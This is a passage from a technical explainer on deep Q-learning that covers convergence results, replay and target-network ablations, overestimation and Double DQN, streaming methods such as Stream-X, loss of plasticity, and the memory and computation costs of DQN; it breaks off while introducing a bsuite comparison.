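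*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that a version of linear Q-learning converges. This version uses a slowly moving target network, keeps the weights within set limits and penalises large weights.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent minimises ½(w − 1.98w⁻)² + ½ηw², where η sets the strength of the penalty. Between copies, w settles at 1.98w⁻/(1 + η), so it shrinks with each copy if η exceeds 0.98. But a penalty that strong also distorts correct estimates. If the target were a fixed 10, w would settle at about 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a "regularised" solution, which generally differs from the one without a penalty.

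Truncation, which limits the values used in the targets, avoids the penalty. With DQN's clipped rewards and discount rate, for example, the algorithm can cut off any value beyond 100. In the two-state example, the target could then never exceed 0.99 × 100 = 99, so w would stop growing at 99, still far from the correct value of 0.

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of linear Q-learning that uses a target network and truncation. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the desired accuracy, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. More data cannot remove the part of the error that depends on how well the function can represent the values.

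### Finite-sample results for neural networks

Some results for neural networks give the error after a limited number of samples. They depend on assumptions about what the network can represent. Realisability means that some setting of the weights gives the correct values. Bellman completeness, a stronger assumption, means that the network can also represent the targets computed from any setting of its weights.

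The two-state function satisfies the first assumption because it gives the correct values when w = 0. It does not satisfy the second, because if w is 10 and the second state ends the episode, the targets are 19.8 and 0, and no single weight produces both.

*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) compares the assumptions of earlier theorems. Fan and colleagues (2020) analyse Q-learning with neural networks and a target network. They assume Bellman completeness and samples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which is only roughly true of a replay buffer. Zhang and colleagues (2023) analyse a version closer to the DQN that people use, with a target network, a replay buffer and epsilon-greedy exploration. They do not need Bellman completeness, but they assume that the network class contains the true action values.

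A designer usually cannot check either assumption, because the true values are unknown. A problem can also be hard even when realisability holds. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best behaviour can be NP-hard even when the correct action values are a weighted sum of the given features. This means that no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

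### When linear Q-learning stays bounded

More recent work changes only how the agent explores, not the Q-learning update. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound under a suitable exploration rule. Under this rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε. Otherwise it uses a softmax, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(κQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and κ controls how strongly the agent prefers high values.

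With κ = 1 and two actions valued at 1 and 2, a softmax picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the weights grow a hundredfold, the values become 100 and 200, and it picks the better one almost always. Meyn's rule divides κ by the overall size of the weights once that size exceeds 1. The probabilities then stay at 27 and 73 per cent however large the weights become, so the agent keeps exploring.

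The proof also requires a small ε and a large initial κ, so that the agent mostly takes the actions it currently rates highest. The Q-learning target uses these same actions, so the data is nearly on-policy. When the weights are very large, the rewards hardly matter in comparison, and nearly on-policy updates shrink the weights.

Liu and colleagues extended this result by proving how quickly the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level. They also ran the method on Baird's counterexample with γ = 0.99, a step size of 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The weights stayed bounded over 1,500 steps in all ten runs, without a target network, a replay buffer or a penalty. In a second paper, *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they proved a rate that holds for almost every run as well as on average.

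These results require finitely many states and actions, decreasing step sizes and an environment in which random actions can reach every state. The second paper also requires that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The proofs do not cover epsilon-greedy exploration, because a tiny change in the weights can change which action has the highest value and so abruptly change the agent's behaviour. They also do not cover neural networks, whose features change during training.

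Weights that stay bounded can still be wrong or keep fluctuating. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two features, in which the weights (1, 0) give exactly the correct action values. Under the adaptive exploration rule, Q-learning also has a second stable solution near (0, 1), which gives a worse action in one of the states. When 500 runs started from a point chosen between the two solutions, about half ended at each.

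In this problem, choosing actions completely at random led to the correct solution from every starting point. In another of Mehta and Meyn's examples, with only one weight, random behaviour could make the weight diverge or leave Q-learning with no solution, while the adaptive rule kept the weight bounded. They have no theory that predicts which kind of exploration will work better on a problem. They recommend training several times, measuring each agent's performance and keeping the best one.

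## What keeps training stable in practice?

No theorem guarantees that DQN's estimates will converge, but in most Atari runs they stay within reasonable limits, largely because of the replay buffer and the target network. Later researchers added normalisation, limits on the size of updates and corrections for overestimation. Some of these additions work well enough that an agent can do without the buffer.

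### Replay and target networks, switched on and off

Mnih and colleagues removed each of the two original remedies in turn to measure what it contributes. They used the same set-up as in their comparison with a linear layer, so each figure is the highest average score during training. The last column gives the score of random play.

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither | Random play |
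|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 | 0 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 | 1,338.5 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 | 68.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 | 148.0 |

Replay mattered more than the target network in four of the five games. In Breakout, the agent lost about a quarter of its score without the target network and 97 per cent without replay. In Seaquest, removing the target network did slightly more damage than removing replay. Without either, the deep network scored about the same as the linear layer in Breakout and Space Invaders, and roughly half as much in the other three games. The ability to represent good values is therefore of little use if training cannot find them.

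The highest score during training can overstate stability, because an agent that peaks and then collapses gets the same result as one that stays at its peak. The test was also short, so its results reflect learning speed as well as stability.

### How large and how fresh the buffer should be

DQN's buffer holds a million transitions, and the agent takes one gradient step for every four it collects. The oldest transition therefore comes from the network as it was 250,000 gradient steps earlier. Enlarging the buffer makes the data more varied but also older, and so more off-policy. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects by also changing how many transitions the agent collects per gradient step.

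The main experiment used 14 Atari games and a simplified version of Rainbow, one of DQN's successors. The table shows the median change in score compared with the standard settings.

| Age of the oldest data, in gradient steps | 100,000 transitions | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | −70.0% | 0 (standard) | +18.3% |
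| 25,000 | −31.9% | +16.9% | not run |

Larger replay buffers and fresher data both generally helped. At the usual rate of four transitions per gradient step, shrinking the buffer tenfold lowered the agent's score by about a third, and enlarging it tenfold raised the score by more than a quarter. Fresher data did not help in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, seemingly because agents that trained only on recent play could not find the rewards.

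The comparison holds the number of gradient steps constant but lets the amount of play vary. To keep a million transitions no more than 25,000 gradient steps old, the agent has to collect 40 transitions per gradient step, ten times the usual number. Collecting the extra transitions needed for the 16.9 per cent improvement takes little time in a fast simulator but a lot on a robot.

The original DQN, by contrast, did not benefit from a larger replay buffer. When Fedus and colleagues made the buffer ten times larger, DQN's score changed by +0.1 per cent at the usual rate of data collection, and by −0.4 per cent when they kept the data as fresh as with the smaller buffer. They then added Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, and only multi-step returns allowed it to benefit from a larger buffer. Removing multi-step returns from Rainbow also removed the benefit.

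For a multi-step return with three steps, the target is:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ maxₐ′ Q(s₃, a′; w⁻)

Here r₁ to r₃ are the next three rewards and s₃ is the state that follows them. The second and third rewards depend on actions that an older version of the agent chose, which the current agent might not repeat. The target is therefore slightly wrong for off-policy data, especially old data, but in these experiments it worked better with a larger buffer holding older data.

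Multi-step targets may benefit from a larger replay buffer because they give less weight to the network's value estimate, which makes divergence less likely. Fedus and colleagues tested this by giving the estimate the same smaller weight in a one-step target, and the larger buffer still brought no benefit. Another possible explanation is that multi-step targets vary more, because they include the randomness of several steps, and a larger buffer evens out sudden changes in the data. When they removed a source of randomness from the games, the benefit of a larger buffer shrank but did not disappear, so variance accounts for only part of it.

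For plain DQN, a replay buffer of more than a million transitions is a poor use of memory. The grid results suggest that a much smaller buffer hurts performance, but they come from Atari. A task with short episodes and few distinct situations may need far fewer transitions.

### Why the largest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning's target uses the largest action-value estimate for the next state. If the estimates contain errors, the largest is more likely to be one with a positive error, so the target tends to be too high even when the estimates are right on average.

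If all m actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, this overestimation equals the largest error. The m errors divide the range into m + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2/(m + 1). The largest error lies one gap below 1, so on average it is 1 − 2/(m + 1) = (m − 1)/(m + 1). The average overestimation is about 0.33 with two actions and 17/19, or about 0.89, with the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick.

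Bootstrapping carries the excess back to earlier states, where the same error can occur again. If every state added fresh errors of this size and nothing averaged them out, the total excess would reach 0.99 × (17/19) / (1 − 0.99), or about 89. This case is extreme, but it shows how modest errors can produce very large values at a discount rate of 0.99.

Tables can also overestimate the value of the best action. Suppose two actions each bring a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so both are worth 0. After one try of each, the larger entry in the table is 1 unless both rewards were −1, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.5. With enough further tries and suitable step sizes, the entries approach 0 and the bias disappears, as Watkins and Dayan proved. A network may keep some of its errors, because it has to fit many states with shared weights.

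Q-learning can overestimate values even when outcomes are not random. In their work on double Q-learning, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the values of each of ten equally good actions, using exact values sampled at a few states and leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. Curves flexible enough to pass through all the samples made larger errors between them, and so overestimated more. The flexibility that lets a network represent complicated values can therefore make overestimation worse in states the agent has not visited.

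Overestimating action values can change which action looks best because the error differs between states and actions in practice. A uniform error would not have this effect. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested, by varying amounts. It still played optimally in Pong, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its score fell just as its estimates began to rise sharply.

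### Double DQN

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced for tabular learning in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates. The algorithm uses one set to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If an action looks best only because its estimate in the first set is too high, its estimate in the second set is not especially likely to be too high as well. Each experience updates only one of the two sets, chosen at random.

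DQN already has a second set of weights in its target network. Double DQN uses the current weights w to pick the action and the older weights w⁻ to value it:

target = r + γ Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w); w⁻)

Suppose the current network estimates the value of "left" at 5.0 and "right" at 4.6 in the next state, while the target network estimates them at 4.4 and 4.9. DQN uses the target network's maximum, 4.9. Double DQN selects "left" because it has the higher value in the current network, then uses the target network's value for that action, 4.4. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the training target is 5.85 under DQN and 5.36 under Double DQN.

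Double DQN adds no weights to DQN. It needs one more pass through the current network for each sampled next state, which adds little computation. With DQN's original settings, it raised the median normalised score over 49 games from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent. The median also rose, from 47.5 to 88.4 per cent, when each test game began from a position in a human expert's game, so the improvement did not depend on replaying a memorised opening.

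| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Zaxxon | 54% | 111% |
| Breakout | 1,327% | 1,240% |
| Chopper Command | 65% | 42% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |

The scores improved in most games but fell in some, as the last three rows show. Double DQN removes only part of the bias, because its two sets of weights are related. Immediately after each copy they are identical, and the method is ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore tried copying the weights every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000. When they combined this with less exploration and a small change to the last layer, the median score from human starting positions reached 116.7 per cent.

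### Double Q-learning in combination with other methods

An improvement to DQN may add little to an agent that already has several others. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined double Q-learning with three-step returns, with prioritised replay of transitions that have large errors, and with three other methods:

- A dueling network estimates the value of a state separately from the relative merits of its actions.
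- Distributional learning predicts how likely different returns are instead of only their average.
- Noisy layers add adjustable random noise to the weights, which replaces epsilon-greedy exploration.

Rainbow achieved a median score of 223 per cent over 57 games, compared with 79 per cent for DQN, and matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames. Hessel and colleagues then removed one method at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step returns hurt performance most, and the full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing double Q-learning changed the median only a little, helping in some games and hurting in others.

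*Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that removing double Q-learning made little difference because another part of Rainbow was already preventing overestimation. Rainbow's distributional method can represent only returns between −10 and 10. Actual returns often exceeded 10, so the version without double Q-learning tended to underestimate them. The ablation therefore shows that a limit on the values can make double Q-learning largely redundant, but not that overestimation is harmless. A designer who widens the limit may need double Q-learning again.

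Prioritised replay helped here, even though strong prioritisation made impossible values more common in the earlier experiments on divergence. A method can make learning less stable on its own and still improve an agent that has other safeguards. The extra methods added little computing time in this case, as the running times of all the variants that Hessel and colleagues compared differed by less than 20 per cent.

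### Training two sets of values

*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) returned to the original idea of training two sets of estimates. The network has two groups of outputs, each with one value per action, on top of shared hidden layers. For each gradient step, the program draws a separate set of transitions for each group. Each group's target uses the next action with the highest value in that group, but takes that action's value from the other group. The targets come from older copies of both groups. The agent chooses its actions in the game by averaging the two values of each action.

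With 512 units in the last hidden layer and 18 actions, the second group adds only about 9,200 weights. The program updates both groups together every eight agent steps, while Double DQN updates its single group every four. Overall, the new method ran 11 per cent slower than Double DQN.

It outperformed Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games, with an interquartile mean score 31 per cent higher, and overestimated less in 42 games. Double DQN, the 2016 correction for overestimation, still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

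Nagarajan and colleagues went on to separate the two sets of estimates further. The more independent the sets were, the less they overestimated, but the scores did not improve in step:

| Design | Score compared with Double DQN | Value estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs only | +31% | mostly too high, but less so |
| Separate outputs and fully connected layers | +32% | in between, often too low |
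| Two separate networks | +23% | lowest, often too low |

Giving each set its own half of the replay buffer reduced overestimation again, but it also lowered the score. The drop was slight with shared hidden layers and substantial with two separate networks, perhaps because each network then has to generalise from only half of the data.

Double Q-learning can underestimate action values because the action with the highest value in one set of estimates may be a poor one, which the other set then values correctly. More accurate values are only one aim among several. Shared layers learn from all the data, and in these experiments that benefit outweighed some remaining bias.

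Fewer updates also helped. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of gradient steps in an 11-game test, the new method overestimated less than Double DQN, but its scores fell. Each gradient step changes the agent's behaviour, so with fewer steps the data and the targets change more slowly. Double DQN did not benefit from the same reduction, so the lower update rate alone cannot explain the improvement. In some games, it also helped to compute the targets using only older copies of the network, rather than letting the constantly changing current network choose the actions.

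### Learning from each transition once

All the methods so far store transitions. In streaming learning, the agent updates its network from each transition as it arrives and then discards the transition, as tabular Q-learning does. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) calls the failure of deep networks to learn well this way the *stream barrier*.

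Researchers tested DQN on 58 Atari games with its replay buffer reduced to a single transition, but kept its target network. For each game, they tried 30 combinations of settings and used the best one for the full run of 200 million frames. Even so, the agent's median score was close to that of random play. Performance was also poor with buffers of moderate size, so a small buffer is not a safe compromise.

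Their remedy, Stream-X, is a set of changes that they applied to several streaming methods. Stream-Q is the version for Q-learning and Stream-SARSA the version for Sarsa. Both build on eligibility traces, an older technique that lets one error correct the estimates for several recent states. The agent keeps a fading sum of past gradients, z, and uses it in place of the latest gradient:

z ← γλz + ∇Q(s, a; w)

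With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, each gradient in the sum is multiplied by 0.792 at every step. When a reward arrives, the gradient from five steps earlier still has about 31 per cent of its original weight. A single update can therefore adjust the value estimates for several earlier steps, whereas DQN first has to draw the right transitions from its buffer. Stream-Q resets the trace after a random action, because later rewards then no longer reflect what the best action would have brought.

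The program normalises its inputs and rewards because it learns from one transition at a time, without the averaging that evens out some differences in scale across a batch of 32. It subtracts a running mean from each input and divides the result by the input's running standard deviation. It divides each reward by the running standard deviation of a discounted sum of past rewards. Unlike reward clipping, this scaling keeps the difference between large and small rewards within a game.

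**Stable hidden layers.** Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the inputs to all the units in a layer from each input and divides the result by their standard deviation, before applying the nonlinear function. Inputs of 2, 4 and 6 and inputs of 200, 400 and 600 both become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Growing weights in earlier layers therefore cannot make later signals grow without limit. The program also sets 95 per cent of the initial weights to zero, though they can change later, so that early in training an update for one state interferes less with dissimilar states.

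**Limited updates.** Let u be the change that the error and the trace call for in a particular weight. The program tracks a slowly decaying maximum of its size, v, and divides by it:

v ← max(βv, |u|),  w ← w + αu/(v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since v is never smaller than |u|, no weight can move by more than α in one step. If u is usually about 0.1 and jumps to 50, v becomes 50 and the weight moves by almost α. RMSProp adjusts its scale gradually, so in the same case it can move a weight by up to about 32 times its step size if it averages over a long period. After the jump, however, an ordinary u of 0.1 moves the weight by only 0.002α under the max-based rule, and with β = 0.99995, v takes nearly 14,000 steps to fall by half.

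Elsayed and colleagues used MinAtar, a set of simplified games, to choose the settings for the value-based methods, then kept those settings for all 58 Atari games. The table gives results from their comparison with Stream-SARSA. A score of 0 means random play or worse, and 1 means the best average score any compared method achieved in that game.

| Method | Stored transitions | Median score |
|---|---|---|
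| DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.662 |
| DQN | 1 | below 0.001 |
| Q-learning with a plain network | none | 0.148 |
| Stream-SARSA | none | 0.975 |

In a similar comparison that included Stream-Q instead, DQN with a million transitions had a median of 0.672. Stream-Q also learned quickly in a shorter test, making at least a quarter of the best observed improvement over random play in most games within 12.5 million frames.

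Which ingredients matter depends on the game. In Frostbite, Stream-Q did much worse without layer normalisation, input normalisation, reward scaling or traces. In Enduro, it needed the limit on updates, but removing any other single ingredient made little difference. The experiments support using the ingredients together when the task is unknown, but they do not show that every task needs them all.

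### Is replay necessary?

The Stream-X results show that a deep network can learn action values stably without a replay buffer. DQN as originally designed still depends on one, as the 2015 ablation showed and tests of a one-transition version of DQN confirmed on many more games.

The algorithms in this comparison also differ in more than storage. Stream-SARSA learns the values of its own behaviour, so it avoids the off-policy element of the deadly triad. Stream-Q is still off-policy, but for most of its training it takes a random action only 1 per cent of the time, so its data stay close to the policy it learns about. Both use layer normalisation and unclipped rewards, and the DQN they were compared with used neither. A DQN with the same improvements and a large buffer might do better than any of them.

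Gallici and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, removed both the replay buffer and the target network. Their method, PQN, plays many copies of the game at once and trains on the latest transitions from all of them. The copies are at different points in the game, so these transitions are varied, much like a random draw from a buffer. Layer normalisation keeps the estimates stable. PQN's scores were competitive with Rainbow's on Atari, and it trained up to 50 times faster than DQN. Gallici and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights makes temporal-difference learning converge with off-policy data and no target network.

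PQN needs a simulator that can run many copies of the environment, which a single physical robot cannot provide. Stream-X works with one stream of experience, so it suits a robot better. Its traces and running maxima store two extra numbers per weight, which takes far less memory than a large buffer of images.

A buffer still lets an agent learn from the same data more than once. Value-based methods such as BBF rely heavily on this reuse to learn within the short limit of Atari 100K, whereas the streaming agents trained for 200 million frames. Replay is therefore most useful when experience is scarce, and agents with plenty of experience but little memory can most easily do without it.

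### Long training and loss of plasticity

An agent can also become less able to learn as training goes on, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. It matters particularly in reinforcement learning because the targets and the data keep changing.

Large updates can make many of a network's units inactive, leaving it with fewer features to work with even though its total number of weights is the same. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 0.5x − 0.1), where the input x lies between 0 and 1, and a large update changes the −0.1 to −2. The sum is now negative for every possible input, so the unit always outputs 0. The gradient for its weights is also 0, so training can't change them unless changes in earlier layers give the unit different inputs.

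Researchers also look for growing weights and for hidden units whose outputs are nearly redundant. If almost all the outputs in a 512-unit layer are copies of ten patterns, the layer can distinguish little more than a layer of ten units. Elsayed and colleagues caution that none of these signs directly measures whether the network can still learn something new.

They tested this ability more directly with a simulated four-legged robot. Every 2 million steps, the floor changed from rough to slippery or back, without any signal to the agent. The experiment compared actor-critic methods rather than versions of DQN, but one of them, SAC, also uses a replay buffer of a million transitions. SAC learned well on the first floor, but its performance collapsed after the first change and did not recover over the remaining 18 million steps. Each time a floor returned, Stream-AC, the actor-critic version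 of Stream-X, did at least as well as it had the previous time on that floor.

Outdated transitions may explain SAC's initial collapse, since almost all the data in the buffer comes from the previous floor just after a change. But a million new steps replace all of these transitions, so they cannot by themselves explain why SAC did so badly for the rest of each period. Smaller buffers helped on some floors but did not restore steady learning. Loss of plasticity is a plausible cause, although the experiment does not establish it.

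Several remedies address the causes directly. Stream-X uses a leaky version of the nonlinear function, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so the unit always has some gradient. Other methods limit the size of the weights, pull them back towards their initial values, or give little-used units new random weights. Clare Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that layer normalisation reduces loss of plasticity, and Elsayed and colleagues found that it also prevents instability within a single task, so the two problems may share some causes.

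Resetting part of the network is a more drastic way to keep training stable. BBF periodically re-initialises its last layers at random and moves its convolutional layers partway towards random weights. The agent can then use its replay buffer to quickly relearn what it lost. A reset would harm a streaming agent much more, because it has no replay buffer.

Larger networks made impossible values more common in the divergence experiments. They also caused a different problem for the first version of Stream-X, which limited the changes to all weights together according to the total size of the trace. The more weights the network had, the less each could move, and in the worst case doubling the number of weights halved every step. The current version limits each weight's change separately, which removes this dependence on size. Elsayed and colleagues have so far tested it only on fairly small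 networks, so it is not yet known how well streaming learning works with much larger ones.

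## What does a Deep Q-Network cost in memory and computation?

The replay buffer that stabilises DQN's training takes up nearly all of the memory DQN uses. The weights of the 2015 Atari network fit in 7 megabytes, but the buffer takes up at least 7 gigabytes. Most of the computation goes into the gradient steps, and choosing actions adds only a few per cent.

### Weights and multiplications in each layer

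The numbers of weights and multiplications both follow from the layer sizes given earlier. Each filter in the first layer has 256 weights and one bias, an adjustable constant added to the weighted sum, so the 32 filters have 32 × 257 = 8,224 weights and biases. The layer produces 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 outputs, and each takes 256 multiplications, for a total of about 3.3 million.

The table applies the same calculation to every layer, for a game that uses all 18 joystick actions.

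| Layer | Weights | Share | Multiplications per pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 8,224 | 0.5% | 3,276,800 | 35% |
| Convolution 2 | 32,832 | 1.9% | 2,654,208 | 28% |
| Convolution 3 | 36,928 | 2.2% | 1,806,336 | 19% |
| Fully connected | 1,606,144 | 94.8% | 1,605,632 | 17% |
| Output | 9,234 | 0.5% | 9,216 | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,693,362 | | 9,352,192 | |

At 32 bits (four bytes) each, the 1.69 million weights take 6.8 MB. The number of actions hardly changes this. The games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) have between 4 and 18 valid actions, and a network for 4 actions has only about 7,000 fewer weights than one for 18.

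The first fully connected layer holds 95 per cent of the weights but accounts for only 17 per cent of the multiplications, because it uses each weight once per pass. A convolutional layer uses each weight at every position of its filter, which is 400 times in the first convolutional layer. Halving the fully connected layer to 256 units therefore nearly halves the number of weights but removes less than a tenth of the multiplications. Shrinking that layer is an effective way to save memory, but saving much computing time requires changing the convolutions.

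### Working memory during training

Training stores four more numbers for each weight. Two of these are the weight's copy in the target network and its gradient. The other two are running averages of the gradient and its square, which DeepMind's version of RMSProp keeps, according to Roderick and colleagues. Including the weight itself, that makes five numbers per weight, or 34 MB in total.

Backpropagation also needs the outputs of every layer for all 32 sampled transitions. Together with the input images, these come to about 50,000 numbers per transition, or 6 MB for the whole sample. In total, the networks and everything needed to update them take up about 40 MB, which fits in the memory of any desktop computer. Once training ends, the agent needs only the 6.8 MB of weights and a little space for intermediate results.

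### Storing a million transitions

An 84 × 84 greyscale image takes 7,056 bytes at one byte per pixel. A transition contains two states of four images each, so storing it in full means storing eight images, or 56,448 bytes.

Most of those images are duplicates. If the current state consists of images 11 to 14, the next state consists of images 12 to 15, and only image 15 is new. A program can save memory by storing each image once, in order, and reassembling the two stacks when it draws a transition. It has to check the flags that mark the end of a game so that it doesn't combine images from different games. The table shows how much memory a million transitions take in each layout. Actions, rewards and flags add a few megabytes.

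| What the program stores for each transition | Bytes | One million transitions |
|---|---|---|
| The new image only | 7,056 | 7.1 GB |
| One stack of four | 28,224 | 28 GB |
| Both stacks of four | 56,448 | 56 GB |
| Both stacks, with 32 bits per pixel | 225,792 | 226 GB |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because the network calculates with 32-bit numbers, and a program may convert the images to that format before storing them instead of afterwards.

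Even in the most compact layout, the buffer takes about 200 times as much memory as the weights, target copy, gradients and running averages combined. Storing ten million transitions would take 71 GB, though a buffer of that size gave plain DQN no benefit in the experiments described earlier.

Real programs often use more memory than the minimum. *R3* (Li, Samanta and colleagues, 2023) measured peak memory in common DQN software with default settings. With a million transitions, an Atari agent needed 40.4 GB, almost six times the minimum. An agent for classic control tasks, which are small simulated problems such as balancing a pole, needed 404 MB, or 404 bytes per transition. The state in these tasks is only a few numbers, so a compact layout would take well under 100 bytes. Much of the rest is probably bookkeeping, since a general-purpose library may store each transition as several separate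 objects. In a driving simulator, 100,000 transitions took 35.5 GB, or 355 kilobytes each. *R3* also found that the network's weights took up very little of the total.

### The arithmetic of training

A gradient step on one transition takes one forward pass through the target network to compute the target and one through the current network to compute the estimate. The backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for each layer's weights and for the outputs of the layer before it. The total is equivalent to four forward passes, which is 37 million multiplications for one transition and 1.2 billion for 32.

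With one gradient step for every four of the 50 million agent steps, training takes 12.5 million gradient steps:

12.5 million × 32 × 4 × 9.35 million ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications

Choosing actions takes one forward pass per agent step, or at most 4.7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications in total, about 3 per cent of the number needed for the training updates.

With 18 actions, a table update takes 17 comparisons to find the largest entry for the next state, then two multiplications and three additions or subtractions. One gradient step takes about 600 million times as many multiplications, but it learns from 32 transitions and generalises to other states.

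A table with as many entries as the network has weights could cover about 94,000 screens. An agent that made 15 decisions a second and hardly ever saw the same screen twice would fill the table in less than two hours and learn almost nothing it could use later.

### When a table is smaller than the network

For problems with only a few measurements, both the network and the table can be small. Suppose the state consists of eight numbers, the network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and there are four actions. The layers have 576, 4,160 and 260 weights, or 4,996 in total. The weights take 20 KB, and a forward pass takes 4,864 multiplications. A gradient step on 32 transitions takes about 620,000 multiplications, far more than a table update, but an ordinary computer can do thousands of these steps in a second.

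The replay buffer again takes the most memory. Each transition consists of 19 numbers: two states of eight numbers each, an action, a reward and a flag. At four bytes per number, 10,000 transitions take 760 KB. The weights, target copy, gradients and running averages together take 100 KB.

With four actions, a table that covers 4,996 / 4 = 1,249 states has as many entries as this network has weights. With eight variables, three bins per variable give 3⁸ = 6,561 states, so the table is smaller only if each variable has two bins. Each variable adds only 64 weights to the network, so with fewer variables the table can have many more bins per variable before it becomes larger than the network. The third column below compares the table with the weights alone, and the fourth compares it with everything the program keeps in memory during training, including a buffer of 10,000 transitions.

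| Variables | Network weights | Most bins per variable: table smaller than the weights | Table smaller than the training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,612 | 33 | about 150 |
| 4 | 4,740 | 5 | 13 |
| 8 | 4,996 | 2 | 3 |

With two state variables, a table can divide the state finely enough for most purposes, and it needs less memory and computation than a Deep Q-Network. With four, which method needs less depends on how many bins the task requires and whether the device has to learn or only run a trained agent. With eight, the table is smaller than the network only when its bins are too coarse for most control problems.

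Mismar, Choi and Evans (2018) used both tabular and deep Q-learning in *A Framework for Automated Cellular Network Tuning with Reinforcement Learning*. They used a table to adjust the transmission power of indoor base stations, because that problem has few states and a table needs less computation. They used a DQN to manage faults across an outdoor network, where a table would have needed millions of entries. A central computer could easily store such a table, since ten million entries would take only 40 MB. But Mismar and colleagues also argued that a DQN learns faster, because each update changes more weights.

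### Early measurements on Atari

Liang and colleagues ran DQN and their own linear agent, Blob-PROST, for 24 hours on the same type of desktop processor, a 3.2 GHz Intel Core i7, without a graphics processor (GPU).

| | DQN | Blob-PROST |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per second | about 5 | 56 (Alien) to 300 (Star Gunner) |
| Memory | about 9.8 GB | 50 MB (Pong) to 9 GB (Battle Zone) |

DQN used almost the same amount of memory and computation in every game because the sizes of its input and network are fixed. The amount Blob-PROST uses depends on how many objects are on the screen. It needed an unusually large amount of memory for Battle Zone, and 3.7 GB for the next most demanding game.

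The measured 9.8 GB is plausible for a program that stores each image once, since the buffer then takes up 7.1 GB. At five decisions a second, the agent would have collected only 432,000 transitions in 24 hours, but DeepMind's program reserves memory for the whole buffer before training starts.

At that speed, DQN's full training run of 50 million decisions would take about 116 days. The linear agent, Blob-PROST, would take between a day and a half and just over eight days to make its 40 million decisions. It played about as well as DQN in nearly half of the games, so it was often the better choice for someone without a GPU.

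A GPU speeds up DQN because it does many multiplications at once, and a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that do not depend on each other. Liang and colleagues cite a speed of about 330 frames a second for DQN on a GPU, which shortens training to a week. Even at that speed, DQN was slower than Blob-PROST in most games.

Software affects training time nearly as much as hardware does. Roderick and colleagues compared DeepMind's program with their own implementation of the same algorithm, running both on a machine with two GTX 980 Ti graphics cards. DeepMind's program processed 271 frames a second during training and took about ten and a half days per game. Theirs processed 985 frames a second and took about three days. They attribute much of the difference to cuDNN, a library of fast neural network routines for Nvidia's GPUs. Without it, their program ran at 268 frames a second,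 slightly slower than DeepMind's.

These times also help explain some weaknesses of the early experiments. At ten and a half days per game, one run on each of 49 games takes 515 days of machine time, and five runs on each take seven years. Mnih and colleagues chose their settings through an informal search on five games because a systematic search would have required too much computation.

### Sixteen algorithms on small tasks

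Many practical problems have much smaller inputs than Atari games. In *Resource Usage Evaluation of Discrete Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Dizon-Paradis, Wormald and colleagues (2024) trained sixteen algorithms on bsuite, a collection of 23 small tasks in 468 variants. Most of the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, and most of the algorithms with a replay buffer stored 10,000 transitions. The whole study took 830 days of processor time.

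The table shows average scores for two groups of tasks, where 100 is optimal. The basic group includes balancing a pole and catching a falling object. In the exploration group, the agent has to find a reward that random actions rarely reach. PPO, introduced earlier, learns the probabilities of actions directly. Boot DQN trains 20 networks and uses their differences to guide exploration.

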